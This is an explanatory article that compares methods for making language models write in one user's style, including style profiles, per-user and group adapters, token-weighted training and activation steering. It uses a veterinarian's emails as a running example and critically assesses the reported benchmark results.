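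### The vet's email from a profile and from samples

A style profile replaces the old emails with a description. The vet's might read:

> Sentences: short, usually under eight words, with contractions.
> Order: the answer first, then the reason.
> Tone: blunt. No greeting, thanks, apology or sign-off.
> Avoid: exclamation marks, "unfortunately", "I'm afraid".

With this profile and her reasons for declining, a model might write, "No. I'm teaching that week. I don't speak at events funded by pet-food companies." This reply follows every rule in the profile, but so would emails from many other blunt people.

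A prompt built on samples might be:

> Here are three emails by the same person.
> 1. "Can't do Thursday. I'm operating. Try Priya."
> 2. "No to the webinar. Evenings are for my own dogs."
> 3. "Not coming to the dinner. Send me the minutes."
>
> Work out how she writes, then write a new email in the same way, turning down an invitation to speak at a conference. She is teaching that week, and she doesn't speak at events that pet-food companies pay for.

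The model might then produce "Can't do the conference. I'm teaching that week. And I don't speak at events that pet-food companies pay for. Try Priya." Dropping the opening "I" and ending with an instruction are both habits of hers that the profile left out, because whoever wrote it hadn't noticed them. But the draft also names Priya, who has nothing to do with this conference, because the model treated a detail of one old email as a habit.

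Neither prompt would help with a letter to someone whose dog has died, though a profile could at least include a warning that it describes only her messages to colleagues.

### Early style profiles

In *Personalized Text Generation with Fine-Grained Linguistic Control*, Alhafni, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) described the style of each of 251 authors with measured features such as text length, readability, and the frequency of each part of speech and of particular grammatical or rhetorical relations between clauses. They divided each feature's range into ten bands and checked whether generated text fell in the same band as the author's. Text from GPT-3.5, which they prompted but did not train, fell in the correct band only 22% of the time on average. The models that did better had learned the features in training.

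Profiles in ordinary language suit a prompt better. In *WEAVER*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe WawaWriter, a writing platform they built around their own models. It keeps a short text about each user's habits, such as word choice, punctuation and preferred sentence length, which a language model periodically rewrites using the user's latest work. The platform puts this profile at the start of the prompt and adds the user's past paragraphs that are most similar to the passage in progress. The design already combines a description with samples, but the evaluation compared the Weaver models with other models as general writers and did not test what the profile contributed.

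In *STEP-BACK PROFILING*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 condense each user's history into a profile, or "gist", of the person's traits and interests, then write from the profile and five retrieved items. This method's ROUGE-1 on LaMP's headlines was 0.195, compared with 0.160 for ChatGPT with retrieval alone, and 0.455 on tweets, compared with 0.391. It did worse at predicting citations, with 62% correct rather than 70%, perhaps because a summary of someone's interests omits the particular papers they know.

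Tang and colleagues conclude that condensing the history matters more than retrieving from it. Their comparison can't establish this, because their method also used retrieval and they copied the ChatGPT figures from the LaMP paper instead of rerunning the model with their own prompts. On tweets, FlanT5-XXL reached 0.459 with no user data. The gist also mixes interests with style, so a better headline may come more from knowing the journalist's usual subjects than from knowing their phrasing.

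### StylePrism and SP-Refine

*Explicit Style Extraction for Personalized Long-Form Text Generation* (Patel, Kini and colleagues, 2026) separated these effects more carefully. Its StylePrism form covers 28 aspects of style in seven categories: word choice, sentence structure, discourse markers (such as openings and transitions), organisation, tone, formatting, and how the style varies between tasks. For each aspect, a language model describes the pattern it finds and quotes evidence, and for most it also lists things to avoid. The model must write "not observable from samples" for any aspect with no evidence in the samples.

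SP-Refine uses the form to correct a draft, in four calls to the same model:

1. The model reads four retrieved samples and fills in the profile.
2. It drafts the text from the samples alone, with an instruction to work out the author's style silently and check the draft against it.
3. It revises the draft using both the profile and the samples, then scores the result from 1 to 5 on word choice, syntax, tone, organisation and formatting.
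4. It revises again, starting with whatever scored lowest and leaving alone anything that scored 4 or 5.

The researchers tested SP-Refine on the three public LongLaMP tasks with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Grok-4.1-Fast and GPT-5.4-nano. They compared it with LongLaMP's own prompt, which contains the same four samples and little more than an instruction to follow their patterns. Three models, three tasks and three overlap scores gave 27 comparisons, and SP-Refine scored higher in 25. The average gain was 10.2%, but gains varied widely. GPT-5.4-nano's METEOR score on reviews rose 36%, from 0.189 to 0.256, while Grok-4.1-Fast's ROUGE-1 score on Reddit posts rose only from 0.3049 to 0.3052.

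An LLM judge that could see the user's real text also rated style from 1 to 5. SP-Refine scored higher in eight of the nine combinations of model and task. The exception was GPT-5.4-nano on reviews, where the score fell from 2.34 to 2.18. The average gain over all nine was 0.21 points, but scores stayed low, especially for Reddit posts, where the best was 2.28.

Patel and colleagues also tested parts of the method alone. Averaging their results over the nine combinations shows where the improvement came from:

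| What the model worked from | Judged style (1–5) | ROUGE-L |
|---|---:|---:|
| The request only | 2.25 | 0.148 |
| Random samples, LongLaMP prompt | 2.35 | 0.154 |
| Relevant samples, LongLaMP prompt | 2.46 | 0.174 |
| The profile, without the samples | 2.66 | 0.171 |
| Relevant samples, told to work out the style | 2.64 | 0.189 |
| Full SP-Refine | 2.67 | 0.191 |

Most of SP-Refine's advantage over retrieval comes from a better instruction. Telling the model to identify the author's style and check its draft raised the judged style score from 2.46 to 2.64 in a single call. The written profile and both revisions, which need three more calls, added about 0.04. Rewriting the instruction is the obvious first step for a developer who already puts samples in the prompt.

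The profile alone seems to do surprisingly well on style on average, but its results differ between word choice and formatting. Compared with the single call that worked from samples, it scored lower on word choice in all nine combinations, but 1.0 to 1.5 points higher on formatting for reviews. A written description can capture a rule such as "one paragraph, no lists", but it misses most of a person's vocabulary. On the overlap scores, writing from the profile alone was worse than full SP-Refine in all 27 comparisons. Li and colleagues had found something similar: removing the old emails from their generator's input, while keeping the summary and important words, lowered ROUGE-1 by 2.6 points.

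Samples can also worsen formatting. With GPT-5.4-nano, the formatting score on reviews fell from 2.70 with the request alone to 1.84 with the single call that included samples. That prompt labelled the parts of each sample ("Rating", "Product", "Summary"), and the model probably copied the labels into its reviews. Adding the profile and revising raised the score only to 1.91.

One advantage of a style profile is that a person can read it and object to what it gets wrong. Patel and colleagues print a full profile that Grok extracted from four abstracts by a networking researcher. It matches a fifth abstract by the same researcher in many respects, including the phrase "In this paper", the single unbroken paragraph and an average sentence length of about 25 words. But it also includes an instruction to avoid the first person, which the researcher uses in the fifth abstract. It quotes "-- SAMPLE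 1 --" as evidence of the researcher's formatting, although the prompt had inserted that separator. The order it describes (problem, method, evaluation, results) is common to a great many abstracts. Without other authors' abstracts to compare, the model can't distinguish this researcher's habits from the conventions of the genre.

Further revision is unlikely to help much, because four old texts don't contain what the user was about to say. Using the user's real text to pick the best of SP-Refine's three drafts changed ROUGE-L by at most 0.008. Letting a model see the real text while revising raised ROUGE-L by 0.07 to 0.13 for DeepSeek and Grok, largely because the revisions reused that text's wording.

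The judged scores should also be read with some caution, because the judge was GPT-5.4-nano, one of the three models under test, and SP-Refine revises its drafts against the same five criteria the judge applies. The judge also compared each draft with the real text, so similar content may have raised the style scores. The study used neither human raters nor authorship verification.

### Style settings in current assistants

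Claude users can upload or paste a sample of their own writing, and Claude generates a matching style from it, according to Anthropic. Anthropic's *Tailor Claude’s responses to your personal style* also lists three ready-made styles: Formal, Concise and Explanatory.

ChatGPT offers presets for its "base style and tone". In December 2025, Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* reported that OpenAI had added separate controls for warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emoji, each of which can be set to more, less or default. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* says that these settings work alongside custom instructions and saved memories, but that a remembered preference for serious answers, for example, may override a livelier preset.

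ChatGPT's controls are for tailoring responses. Claude's custom styles could be used for both tasks, so the vet would need to turn off a style made from her emails before asking about a drug.

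## Training parameters for one user or a group of users

A model that is given writing samples in its prompt has to process them again for every request. In *Rethinking Personalization in Large Language Models at the Token Level* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), LongLaMP prompts averaged 1,364 tokens with the user's old texts and 96 without them. Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a smaller set of texts, can put some of the information from the samples into the model's parameters instead. It can also use everything a person has written, while a prompt may have room for only a few samples.

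Fine-tuning all of a model's parameters for each user would take far too much storage. Each user would need a full copy of the model, which is about 16 GB for a model with 8 billion parameters. Developers therefore usually train an adapter instead.

### LoRA and the cost of an adapter for each user

Most of a model's parameters sit in large tables of numbers called matrices. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves an original matrix W₀ unchanged and adds the product of two much smaller ones:

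$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If W₀ has d rows and d columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d columns. Developers keep r, the rank, small. With d = 4 and r = 1, B is a column of four numbers and A is a row of four. Multiplying each number in B by each number in A fills a 4 × 4 table, so training eight numbers changes all sixteen in W₀. This limits the possible changes, because every row of the table is a multiple of A. A higher rank allows more varied changes but takes more storage.

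B usually starts as all zeros, so the adapter has no effect at first. To train an adapter for the vet, the software gives the model one of her past requests and computes the probability the model assigns to the email she sent. It then adjusts A and B slightly to make that email more probable, and repeats this with her other emails. When she asks for a draft, the system loads her A and B alongside the shared model.

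The cost is easy to work out for an illustrative model with matrices 4,096 numbers wide and adapters of rank 8. One pair, B and A, has

$$2 \times 4{,}096 \times 8 = 65{,}536$$

parameters, compared with 16.8 million in the matrix it modifies. Adapting two matrices in each of 32 layers takes 64 pairs, or about 4.2 million parameters. At 16 bits each, they occupy about 8.4 MB, so a million users would need about 8.4 TB. Real figures depend on the model, the rank and which matrices the developer adapts.

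A large company can easily store that much. Training a million adapters is harder, and so is running them, because the server has to load a different one for each user's request. Adapters are also difficult to correct. If the vet changes jobs, she can edit one line of a written profile, but any trace of the old job in her adapter is spread across millions of numbers.

The adapter is also very large for what it has to learn. Three hundred emails of 20 words each contain 6,000 words, or about 36 KB of text, and the adapter would be more than 200 times that size. With so many adjustable numbers and so few examples, the adapter can easily memorise "Try Priya" instead of learning that the vet tends to end with an instruction.

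### Fine-tuning on one author's books

Training on one person's writing can work very well when there is a lot of it. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared language models with 28 expert writers, most from leading American creative-writing programmes. The task was to imitate 50 well-known authors, including Margaret Atwood and Haruki Murakami, in passages of up to 450 words. The writers and the models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) received the same prompt, which contained 20 excerpts by the author, a description of the author's style and a detailed summary of the passage to write.

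For 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author's complete works:

1. They cut the books into excerpts of 250 to 650 words, leaving out the passage they would use in the test.
2. GPT-4o described what happened in each excerpt.
3. The model learned to write the excerpt from its description.
4. The trained model wrote the test passage from a description. The researchers generated it again if it copied the author's text or left out content, and GPT-4o then corrected its grammar and inconsistencies.

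516 general readers with college degrees and the 28 writers compared a human imitation with a machine one without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own work. When judging style, both groups could also see the author's original passage.

The study reports odds ratios, which can make the preferences look larger than they were. If p is the share of comparisons in which readers chose the machine's text, the reported ratios match

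$$\text{OR} = \frac{p/(1-p)}{(1-p)/p} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2$$

The expert judges' odds ratio of 8.16 for style therefore means they chose the fine-tuned model's text 74% of the time, about three times as often as the human's. The table's shares for prompted models come from applying this formula to the odds ratios.

| Judges and question | Prompted: odds ratio | Machine chosen | Fine-tuned: odds ratio | Machine chosen |
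|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Experts, style | 0.16 | 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| Experts, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
| General readers, style | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 | 57% | 5.42 | 70% |

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), a follow-up with the same basic design, found a similar reversal. Experts preferred the human text in 82.7% of comparisons with prompted models, but preferred the model's text in 62% after fine-tuning. The 131 general readers preferred the model's text in both cases.

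Part of the improvement came from removing the model's default style. In the first study, Pangram, a program that detects machine-written text, flagged 97% of the prompted passages and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Clichés accounted for part of the experts' dislike of the prompted passages, but not measurably for any dislike of the fine-tuned ones.

The study doesn't separate the effect of training from the effect of having more text. The fine-tuned models learned from whole books, while the prompted models and the human imitators had 20 excerpts. The results for fine-tuning come from just 30 machine-written passages, one for each author.

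Training the model and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81 per author, which makes the method look affordable for ordinary users too. Authors with more books did not get better imitations, although the number of books ranged from two by Tony Tulathimutte to 22 by Murakami. Two books may therefore be enough, but this doesn't show whether a few emails would be, since even two short novels of 50,000 words each contain about 17 times as much text as the vet's 300 emails.

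A novelist's books are also more uniform than most people's writing, because editors have worked on them and long stretches share a narrator and a form. The vet's sent mail includes refusals to salesmen, notes to colleagues and letters to owners, so each kind of email provides only a fraction of the examples. The CharacterBot model in *Beyond Profile* likewise depends on a large body of work by one published writer.

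GPT-4o had probably also been trained on a good deal of these authors' prose, and discussion of it, before the fine-tuning. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can make a model reproduce passages of copyrighted books that it has memorised verbatim. Some of what looks like learning a novelist's style may therefore be recall. A model would not have memorised the vet's emails before fine-tuning, so it could not imitate them in this way.

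### One adapter for a group of similar writers

For people with less text, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CARD*, train adapters on groups of users and then learn a much smaller set of numbers for each person. CARD works in these steps:

1. Software turns each user's history into an embedding and groups users whose embeddings are close.
2. Each group gets a LoRA adapter of rank 16, trained on the combined texts of its members.
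3. The group's model answers requests that a member has already answered. Each pair of answers then shows how that person's text differs from the group's.
4. A second round of training learns 128 numbers for each user, which make the user's own text more probable than the group's.

Suppose the vet's group is people who write brief professional emails. If asked to decline a webinar, the group's model might write, "I can't make the webinar. Thanks for thinking of me." The vet actually wrote, "No to the webinar. Evenings are for my own dogs." Training on this pair should make "Thanks" less likely in her emails.

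It may also make "dogs" more likely. Song and colleagues argue that the two answers in a pair share the same content and differ only in style. This is roughly true when someone rewrites a tweet, because the request supplies the content, but the vet's reason for declining was not in the request.

The user's numbers take effect while the model writes. At each step, the group's model gives every possible next token a score, ℓ, and CARD corrects the scores of the leading candidates:

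$$\tilde{\ell} = \ell + \beta\, U(Ph \odot \lambda_u)$$

Here h is the model's current activations, which P condenses to 128 numbers. The operator ⊙ multiplies each of these by the matching number in the user's vector, λᵤ. U converts the result into a correction for each candidate token, and β sets the strength of the correction. All users share P and U, so the system stores only λᵤ for each person. At 16 bits per number, λᵤ takes up 256 bytes, so a million users require 256 MB instead of 8.4 TB.

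Song and colleagues tested CARD on three LaMP tasks and three LongLaMP tasks, using Qwen3-8B. One of the baselines was OPPU (One PEFT Per User), which first trains the model on a task with everyone's data and then trains a LoRA adapter for each user. These are the ROUGE-1 scores:

| Task | No user data | Retrieval with BM25 | Adapter per user (OPPU) | CARD |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Headlines | 0.146 | 0.166 | 0.152 | 0.218 |
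| Paper titles | 0.425 | 0.456 | 0.426 | 0.459 |
| Tweets | 0.497 | 0.500 | 0.498 | 0.521 |
| Abstracts | 0.331 | 0.372 | 0.382 | 0.411 |
| Reddit posts | 0.247 | 0.244 | 0.245 | 0.252 |
| Reviews | 0.292 | 0.382 | 0.295 | 0.405 |

OPPU, which trains an adapter for each user, barely helped except on abstracts, and on reviews it did much worse than putting old reviews in the prompt. This suggests that individual adapters learn little from ordinary user histories, though the researchers who ran the comparison were developing a rival method and may not have got OPPU's best results.

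CARD scored highest in 10 of 12 comparisons, counting both ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L. These comparisons included five baselines not shown here. Its lead was large only on headlines, where the next best method reached 0.178. An appendix reports a 71.7% ROUGE-L gain over the unpersonalised model on abstracts, but the main results show a rise from 0.184 to 0.216, or about 17%.

Nearly all of the improvement in word overlap came from the individual vectors. The headline score was 0.207 with the vector alone and 0.148 with the group adapter alone, which was almost the same as with no user data. The group adapter had a much larger effect on human ratings of how personal the texts seemed, raising them by 73% for headlines over the unpersonalised model. However, the raters scored CARD's paper titles 10.5% higher than the researchers' real titles, so they can't have been judging only how well a text matched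 its author.

CARD needed very little history. Its headline score was already about 0.216 with five past items per user, and it peaked at around ten items. This would help the vet, but it is unclear how personal the vectors are. The shared parts, P and U, are trained on many pairs in which a person's headline is preferred to a model's, so they may learn how human headlines generally differ from a model's. Swapping vectors between users would show how much of the gain depends on the individual.

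### Borrowing from other users when a history is short

*From Personal to Collective* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents LoGo, which also combines shared and individual training but keeps a trained module for each user. LoGo trains one shared adapter on everyone's data in chronological order, continuing from the previous period's adapter each time, so that recent trends count for more. It then freezes this adapter and trains a small "mediator" on each user's own history to determine where that person differs from other users. The prompt can also include a past item or a written profile. LoGo therefore reduces how much data each user has to supply, but not the number of modules the company has to store.

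The 2025 version of *From Personal to Collective* tested LoGo on five LaMP tasks with Llama 3.1 8B. The main test used the 100 users with the longest histories. On label prediction, the best versions of LoGo beat OPPU and two other methods that share knowledge between users. For example, LoGo's accuracy at tagging films was 74%, against 70% for OPPU. The gains on text generation were smaller. LoGo's best ROUGE-1 on paper titles was 0.538, compared with 0.522 for the best baseline, and on headlines it equalled OPPU's 0.216.

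Adding the shared adapter raised ROUGE-L on headlines from 0.170 to 0.182 (7.1%) for the quarter of users with the shortest histories, and from 0.181 to 0.195 (7.7%) for the quarter with the longest. On this task, the shared adapter seems to improve headlines for everyone rather than make up for missing data about new users.

Wang and colleagues also tried replacing the single shared adapter with one for each group of similar users. On paper titles, ROUGE-1 was 0.527 with one group, 0.538 with ten and 0.516 with twenty. Users in smaller groups have more in common, but each group provides less text to learn from.

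Borrowing from other users can only partly help a model imitate one person's style. The model can learn from them how professionals decline invitations, but not the habits that make the vet's refusals recognisable as hers.

### Keeping a user's habits when the request sets a style

A user's writing habits can also conflict with the style a request calls for. If the vet asks for a warm letter to someone whose dog has died, a model that follows the instruction may produce a generic letter that doesn't sound like the vet. *Do Implicit Personalization and Explicit Styles Conflict?* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls this personalisation collapse. The paper's method, PsPLUG, treats personalisation as the difference between what the user wrote and what an unpersonalised model writes for the same request.

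For each past request, the unpersonalised model writes a neutral text or, if the researchers add an instruction such as "warm", a text in that style. PsPLUG then scores both this text and the user's real one:

$$r(y) = \log \frac{P_{\text{personalised}}(y)}{P_{\text{original}}(y)}$$

The fraction divides the probability of the text y under the personalised model by its probability under the original model. Both models receive the same request and style instruction, but only the personalised one receives data about the user. Training raises the score of the user's text relative to that of the model's text. A phrase that is equally likely under both models cancels out, so in principle only what is particular to the user remains.

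PsPLUG doesn't use LoRA. It leaves the model's parameters alone and places three trained embeddings in front of the prompt:

$$[z_{\text{sys}};\ \alpha z_u;\ z_x]$$

The first is the same for everyone, the second comes from a written profile of the user, and the third comes from the request. The coefficient α multiplies only the user's embedding, so a developer can change the strength of personalisation without further training. At α = 0, the vet's profile would not affect her letter. Raising α should bring back her short sentences, but raising it too far might also bring back her bluntness.

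Without style instructions, PsPLUG's gains on LaMP were mostly small. With Qwen3-8B, its ROUGE-1 on tweets was 0.523, compared with 0.507 for the best baseline, but it led by only 0.002 on headlines and 0.001 on paper titles. The baselines included retrieval, written profiles, OPPU and PPlug, which also represents a user as an embedding. OPPU was more accurate than PsPLUG at tagging films but had a lower F1.

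The researchers then added one of four instructions, asking for warm, critical, concise or elaborative writing. On paper titles, the "warm" instruction cut the unpersonalised model's ROUGE-1 from 0.426 to 0.248, while PsPLUG scored 0.476. These scores don't show that PsPLUG followed the instruction, because ROUGE-1 compares the output with the paper's original title, which nobody wrote to be warm and humorous. A model that ignored the instruction would therefore do well. PsPLUG scored slightly higher with "warm" than without any instruction.

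The training may encourage this, because it always treats the user's original text as better than one that follows the instruction. The tweet results give better evidence of a real balance. An LLM judge rated how well each text followed the requested style, and PsPLUG scored highest for all four styles. Human ratings showed similar trends, though people and the judge disagreed more about elaborative writing. The best α also varied. Concise writing changed little as personalisation grew stronger, but elaborative paper titles got sharply worse.

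### Giving more weight to words that depend on the user

Ordinary training treats every token alike. In "Can't do the conference", the opening is typical of the vet, but almost anyone declining would write "conference". PerCE, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, gives more weight to the tokens that depend on the user. It measures this by computing each token's probability twice, with and without the user's profile or old texts, p, in the prompt:

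$$s_i = \log P(y_i \mid p, x, y_{<i}) - \log P(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

Here x is the request, yᵢ is the token and y with the subscript "< i" stands for the tokens before it. PerCE raises scores below 0.8 to 0.8, lowers scores above 5 to 5, and uses the result as the token's weight in training.

Suppose "Can't" is a single token. The model gives it a probability of 0.40 as the first word with the vet's old emails in the prompt, and 0.01 without them. Its score, and therefore its weight, is ln(0.40/0.01) = 3.69. After "Can't do the", the probability of "conference" is 0.80 with her emails and 0.78 without. Its score is only 0.03, which PerCE raises to a weight of 0.8. An error on "Can't" therefore counts over four times as much in training as an equal error on "conference". The model recalculates the weights as training proceeds.

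The researchers tested the scores on 100 short answers written from invented profiles, with the personal words marked. The scores identified these words better than a language model did when asked to pick them out. A search for words that also appeared in the profile found only 26.5% of the personal words. This search would miss "stitch", for instance, in an answer from someone whose profile says they like to sew.

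PerCE trains one model for all users, and each user's old texts still go in the prompt. The training improves how well the model uses them. It requires only modest extra computation, since the second calculation runs on the short prompt without the user's texts.

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-14B and Llama 3.1 8B on the three public LongLaMP tasks, with 2,000 training examples for each. They compared PerCE with ordinary training and with two other methods that weight tokens. LossCE gives more weight to tokens the model predicts badly, and EntCE gives more weight to those it is uncertain about. PerCE's average gain in ROUGE-L over ordinary training was between 10.6% and 15.1%, depending on the model. The largest single gain was in Qwen3-4B's METEOR score on reviews, which rose 68%, from 0.158 to 0.266. On abstracts, ROUGE-L fell by 2% to 3% for both Qwen models, perhaps because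 abstracts leave less room for personal style.

Some of these gains have little to do with personalisation. On the same reviews, LossCE reached a METEOR score of 0.196, about a third of the way from ordinary training to PerCE. The pattern is clearer in an LLM judge's scores for Qwen3-14B. On Reddit posts, PerCE raised the quality score from 22.6 to 53.1, but LossCE reached 51.9. Ordinary training had evidently produced poor posts, and other weightings fixed most of the problem. Averaged over the three tasks, the judge's personalisation score was 25.8 with ordinary training, 27.5 with EntCE and 29.7 with PerCE, so PerCE has an advantage, but a smaller one than the headline figure.

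The gains were also smaller on short texts, averaging 4.4% in ROUGE-L across three LaMP tasks. But they carried over to conversations in which the model had to infer a user's preferences from what the user said. In these conversations, Qwen3-4B trained on reviews scored 2.78 with PerCE and 1.27 with ordinary training, on a scale of 1 to 5.

The weights measure how much each word depends on the user's data, whether because of style or content. If several of the vet's old emails end with "Try Priya", and so does the one the model is learning to write, "Priya" will be far more probable with the old emails than without them. PerCE would then give her colleague's name even more weight than "Can't", and train the model to copy the name.

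## Steering a fixed model while it writes

A system can also personalise text by altering the model's activations during generation, or by changing how it chooses among possible words or drafts. Neither approach requires training anything for the user or putting their old texts in the prompt. Both need access to numbers inside the model, so a company could build them into its assistant, but the vet couldn't add them to ChatGPT herself.

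### StyleVector

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer hands its activations to the next. At any one layer, the activations for a token form a list of numbers, which is also a direction in a space with that many dimensions. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering*, represent a person's writing style as one such direction. Their method, StyleVector, works in three steps:

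1. For each request in the user history, a general model such as GPT-3.5 writes a generic reply.
2. The model to be steered reads the request followed by the user's real text, then the same request followed by the generic reply. The software records the activations at the last token each time and subtracts the second set from the first.
3. The average of these differences is the user's steering vector. The software adds it to the activations for every new token the model writes.

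In symbols, with past requests $x_i$, the user's texts $y_i$ and the generic replies $\hat{y}_i$:

$$s_u = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[h(x_i, y_i) - h(x_i, \hat{y}_i)\right] \qquad h'_t = h_t + \alpha s_u$$

Here h is the activations at the chosen layer, n is the number of past texts, and α is the steering strength. Because both texts answer the same request, the subtraction should cancel the content and leave the style.

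Suppose a layer had only two numbers, the first rising with bluntness and the second with talk of dogs. (Real activations have thousands of numbers, and few have such a clear meaning.) The vet's "No to the webinar. Evenings are for my own dogs" gives (5, 4), and a polite generic refusal gives (1, 0), so the difference is (4, 4). Her "Not coming to the dinner. Send me the minutes" gives (4, 1) against (2, 1), a difference of (2, 0). The average is

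$$s_u = \frac{(4, 4) + (2, 0)}{2} = (3, 2)$$

If the activations for the next token of a new email are (1, 1) and α is 0.5, steering changes them to (1, 1) + 0.5 × (3, 2) = (2.5, 2). This makes the email blunter, but also more likely to mention dogs.

The developer chooses the layer and α by testing several values of each on texts set aside for tuning. Zhang and colleagues used Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, and found that steering worked best from about layer 15. A negative α made the text less like the user's own and lowered the scores below those of the unsteered model.

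### Results and costs

On LaMP and LongLaMP, StyleVector scored higher than the unsteered model on all six tasks, but the gains varied widely. ROUGE-L rose from 0.251 to 0.283 on tweets and from 0.109 to 0.137 on paper titles, but only from 0.2056 to 0.2060 on abstracts. StyleVector also beat both retrieval with two old texts and a separate LoRA adapter for each user on every task.

The paper's costs for two of the tasks show what each method saves:

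| Task and cost | StyleVector | Retrieval | Adapter per user |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Headlines: preparation per user | 22 s | 1 s | 123 s |
| Headlines: time per request | 10.3 s | 12.5 s | 25.5 s |
| Headlines: storage per user | 0.01 MB | 0.83 MB | 17 MB |
| Reviews: preparation per user | 12 s | 0.4 s | 62 s |
| Reviews: time per request | 11.8 s | 8.2 s | 18.9 s |
| Reviews: storage per user | 0.01 MB | 0.10 MB | 17 MB |

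A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each takes 8 KB, so storing one for each of a million users would take about 8 GB. Steering was faster than retrieval for people with long histories, such as the journalists who wrote the headlines, but slower for reviewers, who had written less.

An outside comparison was much less favourable. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *PerFit*, tested StyleVector on the users with the longest histories, also with Llama 2 7B, and reported these ROUGE-1 scores:

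| Method | Headlines | Paper titles | Tweets |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No user data | 0.030 | 0.145 | 0.126 |
| StyleVector | 0.104 | 0.156 | 0.132 |
| Retrieval, four old texts | 0.110 | 0.169 | 0.164 |
| One adapter trained on everyone | 0.186 | 0.476 | 0.527 |
| Adapter per user (OPPU) | 0.191 | 0.519 | 0.539 |

Most of the adapters' lead comes from learning the task rather than the individual user. A single adapter trained on everyone's data achieved nearly all of that lead on headlines and tweets, because it taught the model what a headline or a rewritten tweet should look like. StyleVector had to steer a model that did these tasks badly. Even so, including four old texts in the prompt worked better than StyleVector on all three tasks.

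PerFit trains its changes to the model's activations in two stages, first on all users' data and then on each user's own. It scored about as well as OPPU with 92% fewer parameters on average. The researchers chose this two-stage design after comparing activations with and without personal information in the prompt. They found a large shift that all users shared, with smaller individual shifts around it.

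StyleVector may have a similar shared component, since it always contrasts a person's text with a machine's. Zhang and colleagues report that a simple classifier can separate users' real texts from generic ones by their activations, but that would also be true if the activations only distinguished human writing from GPT-3.5's. Grouping users by their vectors gives better evidence that the vectors carry some individual habits. One group of journalists tended to open headlines with a number and end them with a note in brackets, and another used dashes.

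### Removing content from the vector

As with CARD's pairs of answers, the comparison removes little besides the content that the request supplied, so the dogs stayed in the vet's vector. Averaging over more emails won't remove animals from the vector either if the vet often mentions them.

The same problem appears in one of StyleVector's examples. The vector for a journalist who writes about child safety most closely matched the tokens ":", "ips" (from "Tips"), "for", "What" and "Need". The colon is clearly a stylistic habit, but "Tips for" may reflect the subject, since advice articles for parents tend to contain tips.

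In *From Profiles to Steering Vectors*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to fix this with GLASS, which uses two kinds of vector. The global vector comes from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each activation as a much longer list of feature values, nearly all of them zero. Each feature tends to represent something more specific than a single number in the original activation. GLASS averages these lists over every token the user has written and converts the average back into an ordinary activation vector, v_G.

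The local vectors address a different weakness, which is that people write differently on different occasions. GLASS groups past requests by the words they contain and makes a vector, v_C, for each group. To do this, it contrasts the user's real text, read after some of their own old texts, with what the model writes after seeing other people's. When a new request arrives, GLASS finds the nearest group and adds both vectors, at different layers and with separate strengths:

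$$h'_{G} = h_{G} + \alpha v_G \qquad h'_{C} = h_{C} + \beta v_C$$

The vet's refusals and her letters to grieving owners could thus have different local vectors, which a single average would blur together.

With Llama 3 8B and five past texts per user, GLASS came first on 11 of 12 measures and fourth on the other, which was for reviews. Its ROUGE-1 score on paper titles was 0.488, compared with 0.451 for StyleVector and 0.454 for OPPU. On headlines it scored 0.187, compared with 0.173 and 0.178, and on Reddit posts the three were almost level. The retrieval baseline was oddly weak, scoring roughly half as much as the unpersonalised model on titles, so GLASS's lead over it is weak evidence that GLASS outperforms retrieval. Preparing a user's vectors took about 30 seconds, compared with 140 for an adapter.

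Chen and colleagues also changed the topics and lengths of the past texts, and GLASS's scores fell less than those of ordinary steering. They conclude that the autoencoder separates style from content, but their formula gives reason to doubt this. Converting features back into activations is linear, so averaging the features first gives the same result as averaging the reconstructed activations. If the autoencoder reproduced every activation perfectly, v_G would be the average of the user's activations, including what they encode about topic. GLASS never selects the features that represent style, so any filtering has to come from what the autoencoder fails to reproduce. The filtering does seem to help somewhat: on paper titles, ROUGE-L was 0.406 with the sparse average and 0.383 with a plain one.

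A single average can also lose part of the style. Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026), in *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, made separate vectors for aspects such as tone, perspective, structure and figurative language. For each aspect, a model rewrote a sample of the author's text with the opposite quality, for example turning figurative phrases into literal ones. The vectors all pointed in broadly the same direction. After the researchers removed this shared direction, what remained of the vectors pointed in opposing directions in 60% of pairs, so plain averaging partly cancelled them out.

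A3S gives more weight to components that are large and consistent across aspects. On Reddit posts, it scored higher on an automatic style measure than a single contrast like StyleVector's, by 0.676 to 0.552 with Llama and 0.678 to 0.655 with Qwen. However, the aspects were not cleanly separate. Only about a quarter of the rewrites meant to change structure changed it more than anything else.

### When steering is too strong

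A steering vector can push the activations into states the model would never produce unaided. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) describes how the activations drift away from their natural range as the strength grows or the shifts build up over many tokens. The text then becomes less fluent and more repetitive. Developers can limit the damage by scaling the steered activations back to their original size or capping how far they move along the vector.

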